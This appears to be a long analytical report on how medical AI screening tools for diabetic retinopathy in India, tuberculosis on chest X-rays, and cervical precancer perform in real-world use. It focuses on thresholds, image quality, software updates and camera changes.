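An AUC of 0.955 in the community is still good, and it suggests that a gradable handheld photograph taken by a field worker usually contains enough information to identify referable disease. However, the test was a cross-validation, in which each patient's photographs are held out of training in turn, so the test images came from the same camera and set of sites as the training images. Performance could drop further in a new district or with a different handheld camera.

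### Several products on one low-cost camera

A health authority choosing between products would want to compare them on the same patients. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in and around Chandigarh in northern India, in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*. They invited five companies, four of them Indian. One declined, and the team excluded a product approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) because its specificity was low in an interim analysis. The team called the remaining three products AI 1, AI 2 and AI 3.

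Trained optometrists photographed 250 people with diabetes, using a portable benchtop camera and no dilating drops. Not all of the AI products graded severity, so the comparison used only whether any retinopathy was present. An ophthalmologist found retinopathy in 133 of the 484 gradable eyes. AI 1 flagged 446 of all 500 eyes, AI 2 flagged 122 and AI 3 flagged 106.

Specificity ranged from 14% to 96%. Sensitivity ranged from 60% to 80% according to the abstract, but from 59.7% to 97.7% according to the discussion. The higher maximum is more plausible, because a product with 14% specificity that flagged 446 eyes must have detected nearly all the diseased ones.

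AI 1 may have been bad at recognising retinopathy, or it may just have had a badly chosen threshold, which a company could fix quickly. A single pair of sensitivity and specificity values is not enough to tell which. If the team had collected the score behind each answer, it could have calculated the AUC and compared the products at equal sensitivity.

The team chose AI 3, which had a sensitivity of 68.4% and a specificity of 96.0%. Over the next four months the company trained it further to grade severity, detect macular oedema and advise on referral, so the team had not validated the version that went into use.

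### The chosen product in a community health centre

Between February and June 2022, an optometrist used AI 3 to screen 343 people at a community health centre in the Moga district of Punjab. Duggal and colleagues report that AI 3 had a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 64.7% for any retinopathy. They suggest that the extra training raised sensitivity from 68.4% and that cataracts may have lowered specificity by causing false alarms.

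These figures cannot be right, because the algorithm flagged 124 eyes and the human graders found retinopathy in 189. Even if every flag was correct, sensitivity could not exceed 124 / 189 = 66%. The counts fit if the labels for sensitivity and specificity are swapped. A sensitivity of 64.7% gives about 122 correct flags, and a specificity of 99.6% gives about 2 false ones, for a total of 124. The paper's PPV of 87.4% and negative predictive value (the share of unflagged eyes that are free of disease) of 98.3% also fit the counts only if they are swapped. On this reading, sensitivity hardly changed between the two phases, and there was no surge in false alarms to attribute to cataracts.

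The reported sensitivity of 78.9% and specificity of 98.1% for referable disease are consistent with the counts. The algorithm detected macular oedema poorly, finding only 9 of 34 affected eyes.

The quality check also failed. Human graders could not see enough of the retina to grade 50 of the 686 eyes, but the algorithm rejected only 4 of these and gave results for the other 46. Of the 50 eyes, 21 had cataracts, and the algorithm rejected none of those. A patient with a cataract could therefore get a reassuring result for the retina and no referral for the cataract, which surgery can usually treat. The Thai clinics had the opposite problem, because their strict quality check led to extra referrals.

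Duggal and colleagues report that agreement between the algorithm and the graders on image quality rose from a kappa of 0 in February to 0.74 in June. They attribute the increase to the optometrist's growing skill, but it is weak evidence that practice improved the photographs, because an algorithm that rejected 4 eyes when graders rejected 50 would have an overall kappa of about 0.14.

There is better evidence that the room matters. Duggal and colleagues say that uncontrolled lighting and power problems initially made 26% of images ungradable. *Reach and implementation of human and AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening models* (Chauhan, Vale and colleagues, 2025) describes a later trial in Punjab with the same type of camera. Before the team prepared the screening room, 20 of 80 photographs (25%) were ungradable. After the team blocked the windows, painted the walls black and checked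 the darkness with a phone app, 33 of 400 (8.3%) were ungradable. The team also improved the seating and gave the optometrists more training, so the darker room may not explain the whole drop.

In the same trial, optometrists also screened people at home with a smartphone-based camera. Most homes were too bright, patients moved, and batteries ran down. Screening took 48 minutes per person at home and 28 at the health centre. But 40% of eligible people declined screening at the centre, often because of the distance, compared with 13% at home. Moving screening into a dark room may therefore improve the photographs but reach fewer people.

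In Moga, the study referred 64 people and reached 28 of them by telephone a month later. The paper reports that nine of the 64 (14%) had seen an ophthalmologist as advised, but it also lists five people who went to facilities without eye care, so the true number may be lower. The most common reason for not going was the harvest. Some of the 36 people who weren't reached may have gone.

### Auditing 600,000 screenings

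The best results come from Aravind Eye Hospitals in the southern state of Tamil Nadu, which has used Google's system, ARDA, since 2018. ARDA had screened more than 600,000 people there by the time Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) published *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*. Most of the paper's authors come from the organisations that built or used the system. About once a quarter, they drew a random sample of photographs and sent each one to three ophthalmologists in the United States. The final sample had one photograph from each of 4,537 patients at 45 sites, roughly 1% of those screened.

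ARDA detected severe or proliferative retinopathy with a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4%. It graded the four severe cases it missed as moderate, which still led to a referral, so all the patients with severe disease in the sample were referred. Because there were only 146 such patients, the true rate of missed referrals could be as high as about 2%.

The PPV was 50.7%, because only 3.7% of patients with gradable photographs had severe disease. ARDA graded 257 photographs as severe or proliferative, and about half of those grades were correct. Many patients wrongly graded as "severe" may have had moderate disease or macular oedema, so their referrals may still have been necessary. For the wider category of sight-threatening disease, which includes macular oedema and affected 10.1% of patients, the PPV was 67.9%.

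These accuracy figures exclude ungradable photographs. The ophthalmologists could not grade 596 of the 4,537 photographs for retinopathy (13.1%), while ARDA rejected 947 (20.9%), about the same share as in the Thai clinics. ARDA rejected 32.5% of photographs from people over 60 and 14.9% from younger people, probably because cataracts and small pupils are more common in old age. Brant and colleagues say the quality threshold was set to protect the accuracy of the grades, and that individual institutions could adjust it.

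Ungradable photographs probably accounted for many of the referrals. ARDA graded 674 photographs as moderate or worse and rejected 947 as ungradable, so at least 36% of the sample met a criterion for referral, before counting macular oedema. More than half of these photographs were ungradable. Staff took up to three photographs of each eye and used dilating drops if all were ungradable, so some of the rejected photographs may have had a usable replacement.

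The audit also excluded photographs on which the three ophthalmologists did not reach a consensus. This probably raised the accuracy figures, because photographs that experts disagree on are likely to be hard for an algorithm too.

### What a random sample can detect

When software makes the decision alone, the cases it misses are hard to find. A hospital can count false alarms among the patients it examines, but patients whose disease was missed have gone home. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the same problem in British radiology, where audits normally compare one reader's report with another's. It proposes that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the software called normal. The Aravind audit similarly sampled both flagged and unflagged patients, which made it possible to estimate sensitivity.

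An audit of this size measures average accuracy well but is poor at finding a bad site. It had about 100 photographs per site over four and a half years, and three or four of those showed severe disease. If one site had performed as badly as the worst SMART India site, overall sensitivity would barely have changed. The audit would also be slow to detect a change over time. It included about eight severe cases per quarter, so if sensitivity across the network fell from 97% to 80%, there would still be an even chance that the next quarter's sample would contain no more than one miss.

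A programme could learn more from the same number of expert readings by sampling photographs unevenly. More than 80% of the gradable Aravind photographs showed no retinopathy, so most readings only confirmed that an eye was healthy. A programme could instead audit 10% of the photographs with scores near the threshold and 1% of the rest. To estimate overall accuracy, it would count each audited photograph in the first group as 10 patients and each in the second as 100. Sites could also track the share of photographs that the software rejects, which requires no expert readings. A sudden rise at one site would suggest a dirty lens or a new operator.

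Software updates need the same attention. Brant and colleagues warn that an update meant to improve a model can make it worse. Audits should record which version of the model graded each photograph, because pooling results from before and after an update could hide a decline.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the three studies. The specificity for SMART India is calculated from the counts above, with ungradable eyes included among those without referable disease.

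| | SMART India | Moga health centre | Aravind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Handheld | Portable benchtop | Three clinic models |
| Pupils | Undilated | Undilated | Dilated if needed |
| Operator | Field workers | Optometrist | Clinic staff |
| Place | Homes | Darkened room | Eye centres, diabetes clinics, hospitals |
| Disease counted | Moderate or worse | Moderate or worse | Severe or proliferative |
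| Sensitivity | 62.7% | 78.9% | 97.0% |
| Specificity | 94% | 98.1% | 96.4% |
| Ungradable, by human graders | 16.0% | 7.3% | 13.1% |
| Rejected by the algorithm | 17.8% | 0.6% | 20.9% |

Different definitions of disease account for part of the gap. Severe retinopathy produces many large lesions, while moderate disease can be much harder to see. About three-quarters of the Aravind patients with moderate or worse retinopathy were in the moderate group. A fairer comparison is with an earlier trial of Google's system at two Indian sites, cited by Brant and colleagues, where sensitivity for moderate or worse retinopathy was 88.9% at one site and 92.1% at the other. The Moga product's sensitivity was 10 to 13 percentage points lower than in that trial, and the SMART India product's was 26 to 29 points lower.

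The treatment of ungradable images explains a little more of the difference. The Aravind figures exclude them, but even if the SMART India study had excluded every eye that the algorithm rejected, the product's sensitivity would still be at most 77%.

A cheap camera alone does not seem to cause poor results. The earlier Google trial used a camera from the same product line as the one in Punjab, also without dilating drops. The algorithms probably matter more. Google trained ARDA on more than 130,000 images, including sets from three Indian hospitals, while the SMART India product was trained on images of dilated eyes. The better results after retraining on handheld photographs support this explanation, though that study also removed the worst images.

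The effect of the operator is the hardest to isolate. Field workers used a handheld camera in homes, while optometrists and clinic staff used larger cameras in better-controlled indoor conditions, so operator, camera and lighting changed together. Larger reviews can suggest causes by comparing studies, but they have the same difficulty because cheap cameras, undilated pupils and less experienced operators tend to occur together. *Real-World Prospective Validation and Economic Evaluation of Deep Learning-based Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (Ran, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 47 studies, found that accuracy for referable disease varied with region, pupil dilation, image quality control and grading criteria, among other factors. *From validation to public health impact* (2026) cites a synthesis of 34 real-world studies in which sensitivity averaged 94% and specificity 89%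 on gradable images, and camera type and national income explained part of the variation.

In a direct test, a field worker and a clinic technician would each photograph the same patients with both cameras, and one algorithm would analyse all four sets of images. The result would be useful to the community screening programme that India's armed forces medical services launched in December 2025. According to IANS's *India launches AI-driven community screening for diabetic retinopathy*, medical officers, nurses and healthcare assistants will screen people using MadhuNetrAI, a web-based tool.

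## Tuberculosis screening by chest X-ray: thresholds that do not transfer

A badly chosen threshold may explain why one of the retinal products in Chandigarh flagged almost every eye. Tuberculosis programmes face the same problem on a larger scale. Several products rank chest X-rays well in many countries, but a threshold that detects 90% of cases in one place may detect fewer than two-thirds in another.

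### From an X-ray to a sputum test

Tuberculosis (TB) is a curable bacterial disease that usually attacks the lungs. About 3.1 million of the estimated 10.6 million people who developed it in 2022 went undetected (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024, *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*). Chest X-rays find more cases than questions about symptoms do, but countries with a lot of TB have few radiologists, and readers often disagree about the same image. Some programmes therefore use computer-aided detection (CAD) software in place of a radiologist.

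A radiographer takes a digital X-ray. Software analyses it for abnormalities associated with TB and returns a score, usually from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. If the score reaches the programme's threshold, staff ask the person for a sputum sample. A laboratory tests the sample, usually with Xpert, an automated test for the DNA of the TB bacterium. Some studies also culture the sputum, which means growing any bacteria in it. People who score below the threshold normally go home without a sputum test unless they have symptoms.

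The score is not a probability of disease. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) analysed a Ugandan screening programme in which only 12 of 421 people (2.9%) who scored between 0.5 and 0.59 tested positive. A programme therefore has to choose its threshold by its consequences, since a lower one catches more cases but uses more sputum tests. The World Health Organization (WHO) has set a minimum target of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity for triage tests, which select people for further testing.

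### Why the AUC can hold up while sensitivity falls

The AUC depends only on how the scores rank cases against non-cases, not on how high they are. Suppose five people with TB score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 40, and five people without it score 50, 30, 20, 10 and 5. Of the 25 pairs of a case and a non-case, only one is in the wrong order (the case scores 40 and the non-case 50), so the AUC is 24/25 = 0.96. A threshold of 55 catches four of the five cases and raises no false alarms.

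Now suppose that a different X-ray machine halves every score. The order stays the same, so the AUC is still 0.96, but the highest score is now 45 and a threshold of 55 detects no cases. Lowering the threshold to 27.5 would restore the original performance. More generally, if S is the score of a random case, t is the threshold and g is any increasing function, replacing each score by g(score) does not change the AUC but changes sensitivity from P(S ≥ t) to P(g(S) ≥ t). Changing the threshold to g(t) would restore the original performance.

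Real shifts are rarely this simple. If patients at a new site have milder disease, their scores fall while those of healthy people do not, so the AUC falls too. The drop may be small, though, because most healthy people score close to zero. A patient whose score falls from 60 to 30 still ranks above nearly all of them but is now below a threshold of 50.

### Twelve products on the same X-rays

Qin and colleagues compared 12 commercial software products on chest X-rays from South Africa's 2017–2019 national TB survey. Survey staff had screened 35,191 people and asked for sputum from the 9,066 who had TB symptoms or an abnormal X-ray. The researchers used X-rays from 258 people with TB confirmed by Xpert or culture and from a random sample of 516 people without TB. They ran the software themselves, and the developers did not see these X-rays.

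The table gives each product's AUC, the threshold that brought its sensitivity closest to 90%, and its specificity at that threshold. CAD4TB scores run from 0 to 100 and the others from 0 to 1.

| Product | AUC | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit | 0.902 | 0.07 | 89.9% | 67.7% |
| Nexus | 0.897 | 0.48 | 89.9% | 67.1% |
| qXR | 0.878 | 0.18 | 90.3% | 62.3% |
| JF CXR-2 | 0.865 | 0.23 | 89.5% | 62.7% |
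| Xvision | 0.861 | 0.11 | 89.9% | 58.6% |
| ChestEye | 0.84–0.86 | 0.08 | 89.1% | 61.3% |
| InferRead | 0.84–0.86 | 0.26 | 90.3% | 54.9% |
| CAD4TB | 0.84–0.86 | 3 | 89.9% | 55.7% |
| Genki | 0.84–0.86 | 0.02 | 89.5% | 54.5% |
| TiSepX-TB | Below 0.80 | 0.18 | 89.9% | 48.0% |
| XrayAME | Below 0.80 | 0.02 | 88.4% | 36.9% |
| RADIFY | Below 0.80 | 0.02 | 82.6% | 32.5% |

Lunit and Nexus performed almost identically, but Nexus needed a threshold about seven times as high. At a threshold of 0.5, the midpoint that some manufacturers recommend, Nexus had a sensitivity of 89.1% and Lunit 80.2%, while ChestEye and XrayAME caught fewer than half of the cases. If a country used one threshold for several products, the share of cases missed would vary widely between clinics using different products.

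The thresholds also differed from those in earlier studies of the same software. A previous evaluation put CAD4TB's threshold for 90% sensitivity at 50. That evaluation used X-rays from 24,079 people who attended three screening centres in Dhaka, according to AuntMinnie's *AI could help diagnose TB in developing countries*. In the South African sample, the same version of CAD4TB would have a sensitivity of only 64.0% at a threshold of 50. It would miss 93 of the 258 cases, compared with 26 at a threshold of 3.

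CAD4TB still ranked the South African X-rays fairly well. The median score was 2 for people without TB and 70 for those with it, but a quarter of those with TB scored 27 or lower. Milder disease is a plausible reason for these low scores. Only 43% of the South Africans with TB reported any symptoms, whereas the people in Dhaka had gone to a screening centre on their own or by referral. The study did not test this explanation, and differences in X-ray machines or patients' ages could also have contributed.

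Other products had similar problems. In *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* (2021), thresholds of 0.441 for qXR, 46 for CAD4TB and 0.538 for InferRead each gave a sensitivity above 95% in a sample where 72% were 55 or older. Qin and colleagues calculate that the same thresholds would give sensitivities of 83%, 66% and 76% on the South African X-rays.

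They also modelled a group of 9,000 people in which 2%, or 180, have TB. At its 90% threshold, Lunit would find 162 of them and refer about 3,000 people for a sputum test. If the laboratory could test only 900 people, the threshold would have to rise and Lunit would find about 135. Finding the other 27 cases would therefore take about 78 additional tests per case, compared with fewer than 7 per case for the first 135.

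These figures come from a sample that left out people who had neither symptoms nor an abnormal X-ray, because the survey had not tested their sputum. Some of them may have had TB that does not show on an X-ray, so the products' sensitivity in the whole population is probably lower. Specificity seems more likely to be higher, although Qin and colleagues expect it to be lower too. Most of the people left out were healthy and had clear X-rays, which the software would have scored low. Sung and colleagues make the same argument to explain why specificity was higher in their Ugandan study, which counted everyone screened, than in previous evaluations.

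The sample was also small for comparing 12 products. Qin and colleagues calculate that they needed 291 cases, so the modest differences in the middle of the table may be due to chance.

### Scarred lungs, older patients and HIV

Previous TB often leaves scars that resemble active disease. At a threshold of 0.5, qXR had a specificity of 87.3% in people who had never had TB but only 37.3% in those who had. Setting a separate threshold for each group did not solve the problem. Reaching 90% sensitivity required a threshold of 0.14 for people without previous TB and 0.34 for those with it, which gave specificities of 66.2% and 33.0%. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) suggest in their review, *Beyond overall accuracy*, that comparing the new X-ray with an old one may be more useful.

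Age had a similar effect. All the products except RADIFY ranked X-rays better in people aged 15 to 34 than in those aged 55 or older, who are more likely to have scars from TB or another lung disease.

HIV can cause the reverse problem, because TB in people with advanced HIV may look less typical on an X-ray. The South African AUCs were generally lower in people with HIV, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Only 65 of the people with TB were known to have HIV, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

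Chen and colleagues cite stronger evidence from a Zambian study, in which software had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 72% in people without HIV, compared with 82% and 65% in people with HIV. In a pooled analysis, older versions of CAD4TB and qXR were about 13 percentage points less sensitive in people with HIV, but Lunit was not. Chen and colleagues conclude that a low score should never delay a sputum test that a person with HIV would otherwise receive. WHO recommends immediate sputum and urine tests for people with HIV who have TB symptoms or advanced HIV disease, among others.

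### Patients with a cough in seven countries

A larger study, *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026), tested seven products on X-rays from 3,901 adults who had gone to outpatient clinics with a cough of at least two weeks. The clinics were in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam.

At 90% sensitivity, specificity ranged from 30.9% to 73.5%. CAD4TB had the highest, and qXR and Lunit's INSIGHT CXR also reached WHO's 70% target. In the South African survey, CAD4TB had ranked seventh of 12 on the same measure. A buyer should therefore be as cautious about applying a product ranking to a new population as about applying a threshold.

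Accuracy varied between countries and patient groups. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, a common threshold gave lower sensitivity in women and people with HIV, and lower specificity in men, older people and those who had had TB before. The difference between women and men would be expected if women's scores were simply lower overall, which a separate threshold can correct for.

Separate thresholds improved the results for most groups, but not for people with HIV, people aged 50 or older, or people with previous TB. A new threshold can correct for a change in the scale of the scores, but it cannot separate people with TB from people without it when their X-rays look alike.

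### Separate thresholds for age and sex

Sung and colleagues analysed mass screening results from 52,835 people aged 15 or older in Uganda. Staff screened them with a portable X-ray machine and qXR at health facilities, markets and transport hubs around Kampala. For most of the study, staff requested sputum from everyone who scored 0.1 or more, whether or not they had symptoms. Of the 7,219 people with valid Xpert results, 382 (5.3%) tested positive.

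If tests are scarce, a programme finds the most cases by testing the people most likely to test positive. But people with the same X-ray score can have different chances of testing positive, depending on their group. TB was about four times as common in men as in women. People aged 40 or older had abnormal X-rays nearly three times as often as younger people, though TB was about equally common in both age groups. For each group, the researchers estimated the score at which 2% of people would test positive, or one case found per 50 tests.

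| Group | Threshold for a 2% chance of a positive test |
|---|---|
| Men aged 15–39 | 0.47 |
| Men aged 40 or older | 0.53 |
| Women aged 15–39 | 0.52 |
| Women aged 40 or older | 0.89 |

Together, these thresholds had a sensitivity of 76.9% and a specificity of 96.1%. A single threshold of 0.65 had the same specificity and a sensitivity of 75.0%. The separate thresholds found about two more cases for every 100 people with TB, without more false alarms. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046) and may be overestimated, because the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same people. The separate thresholds also put older women at a disadvantage, because a woman of 50 with a score of 0.7 would not get a sputum test, while a man of 25 with a score of 0.5 would.

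The sensitivities depend heavily on an assumption about people who were not tested. More than 83% of those screened (43,886 people) scored below 0.1, and Sung and colleagues assumed that 0.1% of them, about 44 people, would have tested positive. If the true rate were 0.3%, the national prevalence, about 132 would have tested positive. Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.1 would then fall from 89.9% to 74.5%, and the AUC from 0.92 to 0.83. The small gain from separate thresholds hardly changed under the different assumptions.

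### New software and different X-ray machines

A software update can shift the scores even if the patients and equipment stay the same. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) used X-rays from community screening in Ho Chi Minh City. Chen and colleagues report that the median score rose from 0.35 in one version to 0.61 in another. Keeping the old threshold would have cut specificity from 45.8% to 23.1%, raising the number of unnecessary sputum tests from 542 to 769 per 1,000 people without TB. With a new threshold, the updated software regained 90% sensitivity but was not significantly more specific than the old version.

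*Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* (2025) found that CAD4TB versions 6 and 7 needed very different thresholds for the same sensitivity in South Africa and Lesotho. Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), in *CAD4TB software updates*, had called for caution by users and regulation by authorities. Updates can still be worthwhile, since Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, found that newer versions of CAD4TB and qXR had significantly higher AUCs than their predecessors on 12,890 X-rays. But a programme that installs a better version and keeps its old threshold may still miss more cases or overwhelm its laboratory.

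There is less evidence on X-ray hardware. The 2021 evaluation of 12 products found that the X-ray equipment affected the performance of some products, which is a case of acquisition shift. A draft WHO specification (2024) for manufacturers seeking WHO prequalification restricts the software to images from digital X-ray machines and excludes scanned film. It also requires manufacturers to state the software version and release date, and to explain why any test results they submit from an earlier version still apply.

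### WHO's position

Since 2021, WHO has recommended detection software as an alternative to human readers for screening and triage in people aged 15 or older (WHO, 2021). The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rates the certainty of the evidence as low. In June 2025, a WHO policy statement approved six products after an independent assessment by the diagnostics organisation FIND. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reproduces the announcement, which stresses that anyone who screens positive needs a confirmatory test before treatment. Approval means that a product met WHO's performance standards, but it does not specify which threshold a clinic should use.

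WHO expects programmes to work out their thresholds locally. Its 2021 toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, includes a study protocol and an online tool. A programme collects X-ray scores and sputum results from local people, then uses the tool to calculate sensitivity, specificity, the number of missed cases and the cost of follow-up tests at a range of thresholds. It can weigh these against its budget and goals.

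The main expense is finding enough people with TB. Qin and colleagues, following the toolkit, calculated that estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes at least 138 confirmed cases. Where 2% of people have TB, a programme would have to test about 6,900 people to find that many.

### A threshold for Manila

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) used a simpler method in Tondo, a crowded and largely poor district of Manila. Staff took X-rays in a truck that visited different neighbourhoods, and people with a high score or TB symptoms gave sputum on the spot. Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, describe how the team set the threshold for CAD4TB version 7:

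1. Before the software arrived, radiologists at the truck had referred 224 of 641 people (35%) for an Xpert test because of their X-rays.
2. The team ran the 641 stored X-rays through CAD4TB and ranked the scores from highest to lowest. The 224th score was 27.03, so a threshold of 27.03 would refer the same share of people as the radiologists had.
3. The team chose a slightly lower starting threshold, 25, to miss fewer cases.
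4. It calculated the highest referral rate the laboratory could handle. The software could refer 30 people a day, and the truck screened up to 87, so the limit was 30 / 87, or about 35%.
5. After two weeks, the software had referred 33 of 88 people (37.5%), which was over the limit. A threshold of 28 would have referred 29 of them, so the team raised it to 28.
6. Over nearly eight months at 28, the software referred 32.6% of 7,994 people. Only 7 of the 473 sputum samples from people who scored between 28 and 31 were positive (1.5%), so the team raised the threshold to 32. The referral rate then fell to 24.7%.

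The decision in step 5 rested on very little data. If the true rate were 35%, a result of 33 out of 88 could easily occur by chance. But the team kept checking, so a mistake would not have lasted long. The team also bought two more Xpert machines and hired technicians, so the laboratory's capacity was not entirely fixed.

The next table shows how many tests each threshold would have required, and how many cases it would have found, among people who scored 28 or more. The last column shows the number of additional tests per additional case, compared with the row above.

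| Threshold | Sputum tests | Cases found | Additional tests per additional case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 639 | 252 | – |
| 40 | 1,255 | 314 | 10 |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 30 |
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | 57 |

Raising the threshold from 28 to 32 saved 402 tests but missed 7 of the 340 cases (2%). The manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 would have saved 1,579 tests but missed 88 cases (26%), which the team considered unacceptable. These figures support choosing 32 over 60. Choosing 28 over 32 would require about 57 more tests for each additional case found, and whether that is too many depends on what else the laboratory could do with them.

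After the threshold was raised to 32, the share of screened people with a positive test fell from 4.9% to 4.2%. The 2% of cases that the higher threshold missed would explain a fall of only about 0.1 percentage points. The rest may be due to chance or differences between the neighbourhoods the truck visited.

Staff doubted the software when it disagreed with a radiologist, but the interviews suggest that seeing the results and being able to adjust the threshold made them more confident in it. The project screened 14,739 people and found 633 cases.

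### What the Manila method cannot show

Matching the radiologists' referral rate does not mean matching their accuracy. The software and the radiologists could each refer 224 people and choose many different ones. If π is the prevalence,

referral rate = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

The referral rate alone does not determine both sensitivity and specificity. Suppose 5% of people have TB and 35% are referred. Specificity would be 68% if sensitivity were 90%, and 66% if sensitivity were 60%. Most referrals are false alarms in either case, so the referral rate is almost no help in estimating how many cases the programme misses.

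Monitoring Xpert results does not reveal all the cases below the threshold, because people who scored below it gave sputum only if they had symptoms or a radiologist overrode the software. The 340 cases in the table are only those the programme found among people who scored at least 28. Carnimeo and colleagues report sensitivities of 96% at a threshold of 28 and 97% at 32. Raising the threshold cannot increase sensitivity within the same group of people, so these figures cannot describe the trade-off between the two thresholds.

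While the threshold was 28, the software referred 2,608 of 7,994 people, and 392 of them tested positive. The other 5,386 scored too low for a referral. If 0.3% of them had TB, the programme missed about 16 cases and its sensitivity was 96%. If 1% had it, the programme missed about 54 and its sensitivity was 88%. Symptom screening may have caught some of these people, but many people with TB have no symptoms. The project's referral data would look the same in either case.

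### A full local study or a quick calibration?

The main argument for a full study is that researchers can learn how many cases the software misses only by testing people with low scores. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* (2021) recommends testing the sputum of everyone in a pilot instead of starting with a threshold. Chen and colleagues report that radiologists in that study, from rural South Africa, had read 19 of 99 confirmed cases as normal. They also cite a survey in Lesotho in which estimated TB prevalence ranged from 0.83% to 2.72%, depending on how the analysts treated people without test results.

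Carnimeo and colleagues reply that many programmes lack the time, money and research staff for such a study. In Tondo, finding 138 cases at the project's overall yield of 4.3% would take about 3,200 tests. With a limit of 30 tests a day and three screening days a week, that means about eight months of testing, during which the truck could screen only about a third as many people as usual. A new version of the software might then make the result obsolete. Even a full study can miss cases if it relies on one sputum test per person. Chen and colleagues describe a study of people who lived with TB patients in which a single routine Xpert test detected only 7 of 23 cases.

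The choice between a quick calibration and a full study depends partly on what a programme has to decide. If it can do only 30 tests a day, it will find the most cases by testing the 30 people with the highest risk, whatever the software's sensitivity. The number of tests then fixes the threshold, and a quick calibration like Tondo's is enough. A full study becomes more valuable if the programme can buy more tests, because it needs to know how many more cases they would find. A full study is also more valuable if staff intend to tell people with low scores that they do not have TB.

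As a compromise, Chen and colleagues suggest testing a random sample of people below the threshold and weighting the results to represent everyone in that group. Suppose the Tondo team had tested 402 of the 5,386 low scorers, the number of tests it saved by raising the threshold from 28 to 32. If all 402 had tested negative, the team could have been 95% confident that fewer than about 0.75% of low scorers would test positive. That would mean at most 40 missed cases and a sensitivity of at least 91% for cases that Xpert can detect.

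## Cervical cancer screening by camera: a model tied to its device

Changing the threshold, as tuberculosis programmes do, doesn't help if a model can no longer rank cases above non-cases. This happened to a classifier for photographs of the cervix, whose AUC for precancer fell from 0.82 to 0.60 when researchers tested it on images from a phone that was not in its training data. They concluded that a new camera harms the model more than a new country does. The evidence that a new camera causes serious damage is good, but the evidence that a new country causes little damage is much weaker.

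### Looking for white patches

Cervical cancer kills more than 300,000 women a year, mostly in low- and middle-income countries. Nearly all cases start with human papillomavirus (HPV), a common sexually transmitted virus. In a small share of infected women, the virus leads to precancer, abnormal tissue that a health worker can destroy with heat or cut out before it becomes cancer. Pathologists grade this tissue from CIN1 (mild) to CIN3 (severe), and "CIN2+" means CIN2 or worse.

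Many clinics without laboratories screen by visual inspection with acetic acid (VIA). A nurse wipes the cervix with dilute acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, waits a few minutes and looks for patches that turn white. VIA is cheap and gives an immediate result, so the nurse can often treat the woman at the same visit. But inflammation and harmless infections can look like precancer, and nurses differ in skill. *Internal validation of Automated Visual Evaluation (AVE) on smartphone images* (Hu, Mwanahamuntu and colleagues, 2024) reports that published estimates range from 22% to 91% for VIA's sensitivity and from 47% to 99% for its specificity. A WHO meta-analysis gives an average sensitivity of 66% and an average specificity of 87%.

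WHO now recommends an HPV test as the first step in screening where countries can afford it. Women who test negative have a very low risk of cervical cancer for several years. Most women who test positive don't have precancer, so they need a second test to identify those who do. An image classifier could serve as that second test, or help nurses carry out visual inspection with acetic acid (VIA) more consistently.

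Testing for HPV first raises the prevalence of precancer among the women the classifier assesses, so more of its positive results are correct. *The development of “automated visual evaluation” for cervical cancer screening* (Desai, Befano and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 1% of women in the general population have precancer, compared with more than 5% of those with HPV. A classifier with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 86% would have a PPV of about 6% at a prevalence of 1% and 24% at a prevalence of 5%.

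### The first model and its film camera

Hu and colleagues introduced the name automated visual evaluation (AVE) in 2019 with the first promising classifier. They trained and tested it on photographs from a long-running study in Guanacaste, Costa Rica, and reported an AUC of 0.91, with a sensitivity of 97.7% and a specificity of 84% in women aged 25 to 49. A small team of highly trained nurses had taken the photographs with a cerviscope, a fixed-focus film camera with a ring of light around the lens. The cerviscope has since gone out of production, so the model needed a new camera before clinics could use it.

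Desai and colleagues, who included some of the original developers, describe the problems they had trying to turn AVE into a clinical test. Some appeared before they changed the camera. One version had an AUC of 0.94 on the images used to tune it, but 0.86 on held-out images from the same study. Another easily separated clear precancers from clearly healthy cervixes, but did less well when the test included the many images in between. AVE could also give opposite answers for two nearly identical photographs of the same woman.

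Moving to phones and digital cameras added problems. A model trained on one device tended to work well only on that device, because it had learned pixel patterns specific to the camera. Lighting, camera software and the nurse's technique also affected the images. Without a separate quality check, a model trained on phone images gave the label "negative" to a badly blurred photograph and to a picture that did not show a cervix.

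Desai and colleagues recommended using a dedicated device until someone developed a model that worked across cameras. They also cited the slow connections in Google's eye-screening clinics as a reason to run AVE on the device itself.

### A middle class and repeatable answers

*Assessing generalizability of an AI-based visual test for cervical cancer screening* (Ahmed, Egemen and colleagues, 2024) tested a redesigned classifier. Its training and internal test data consisted of 17,013 images of 9,462 women from five studies. The data covered several institutions and populations but only two kinds of camera, cerviscopes and digital single-lens reflex cameras, with no images from phones.

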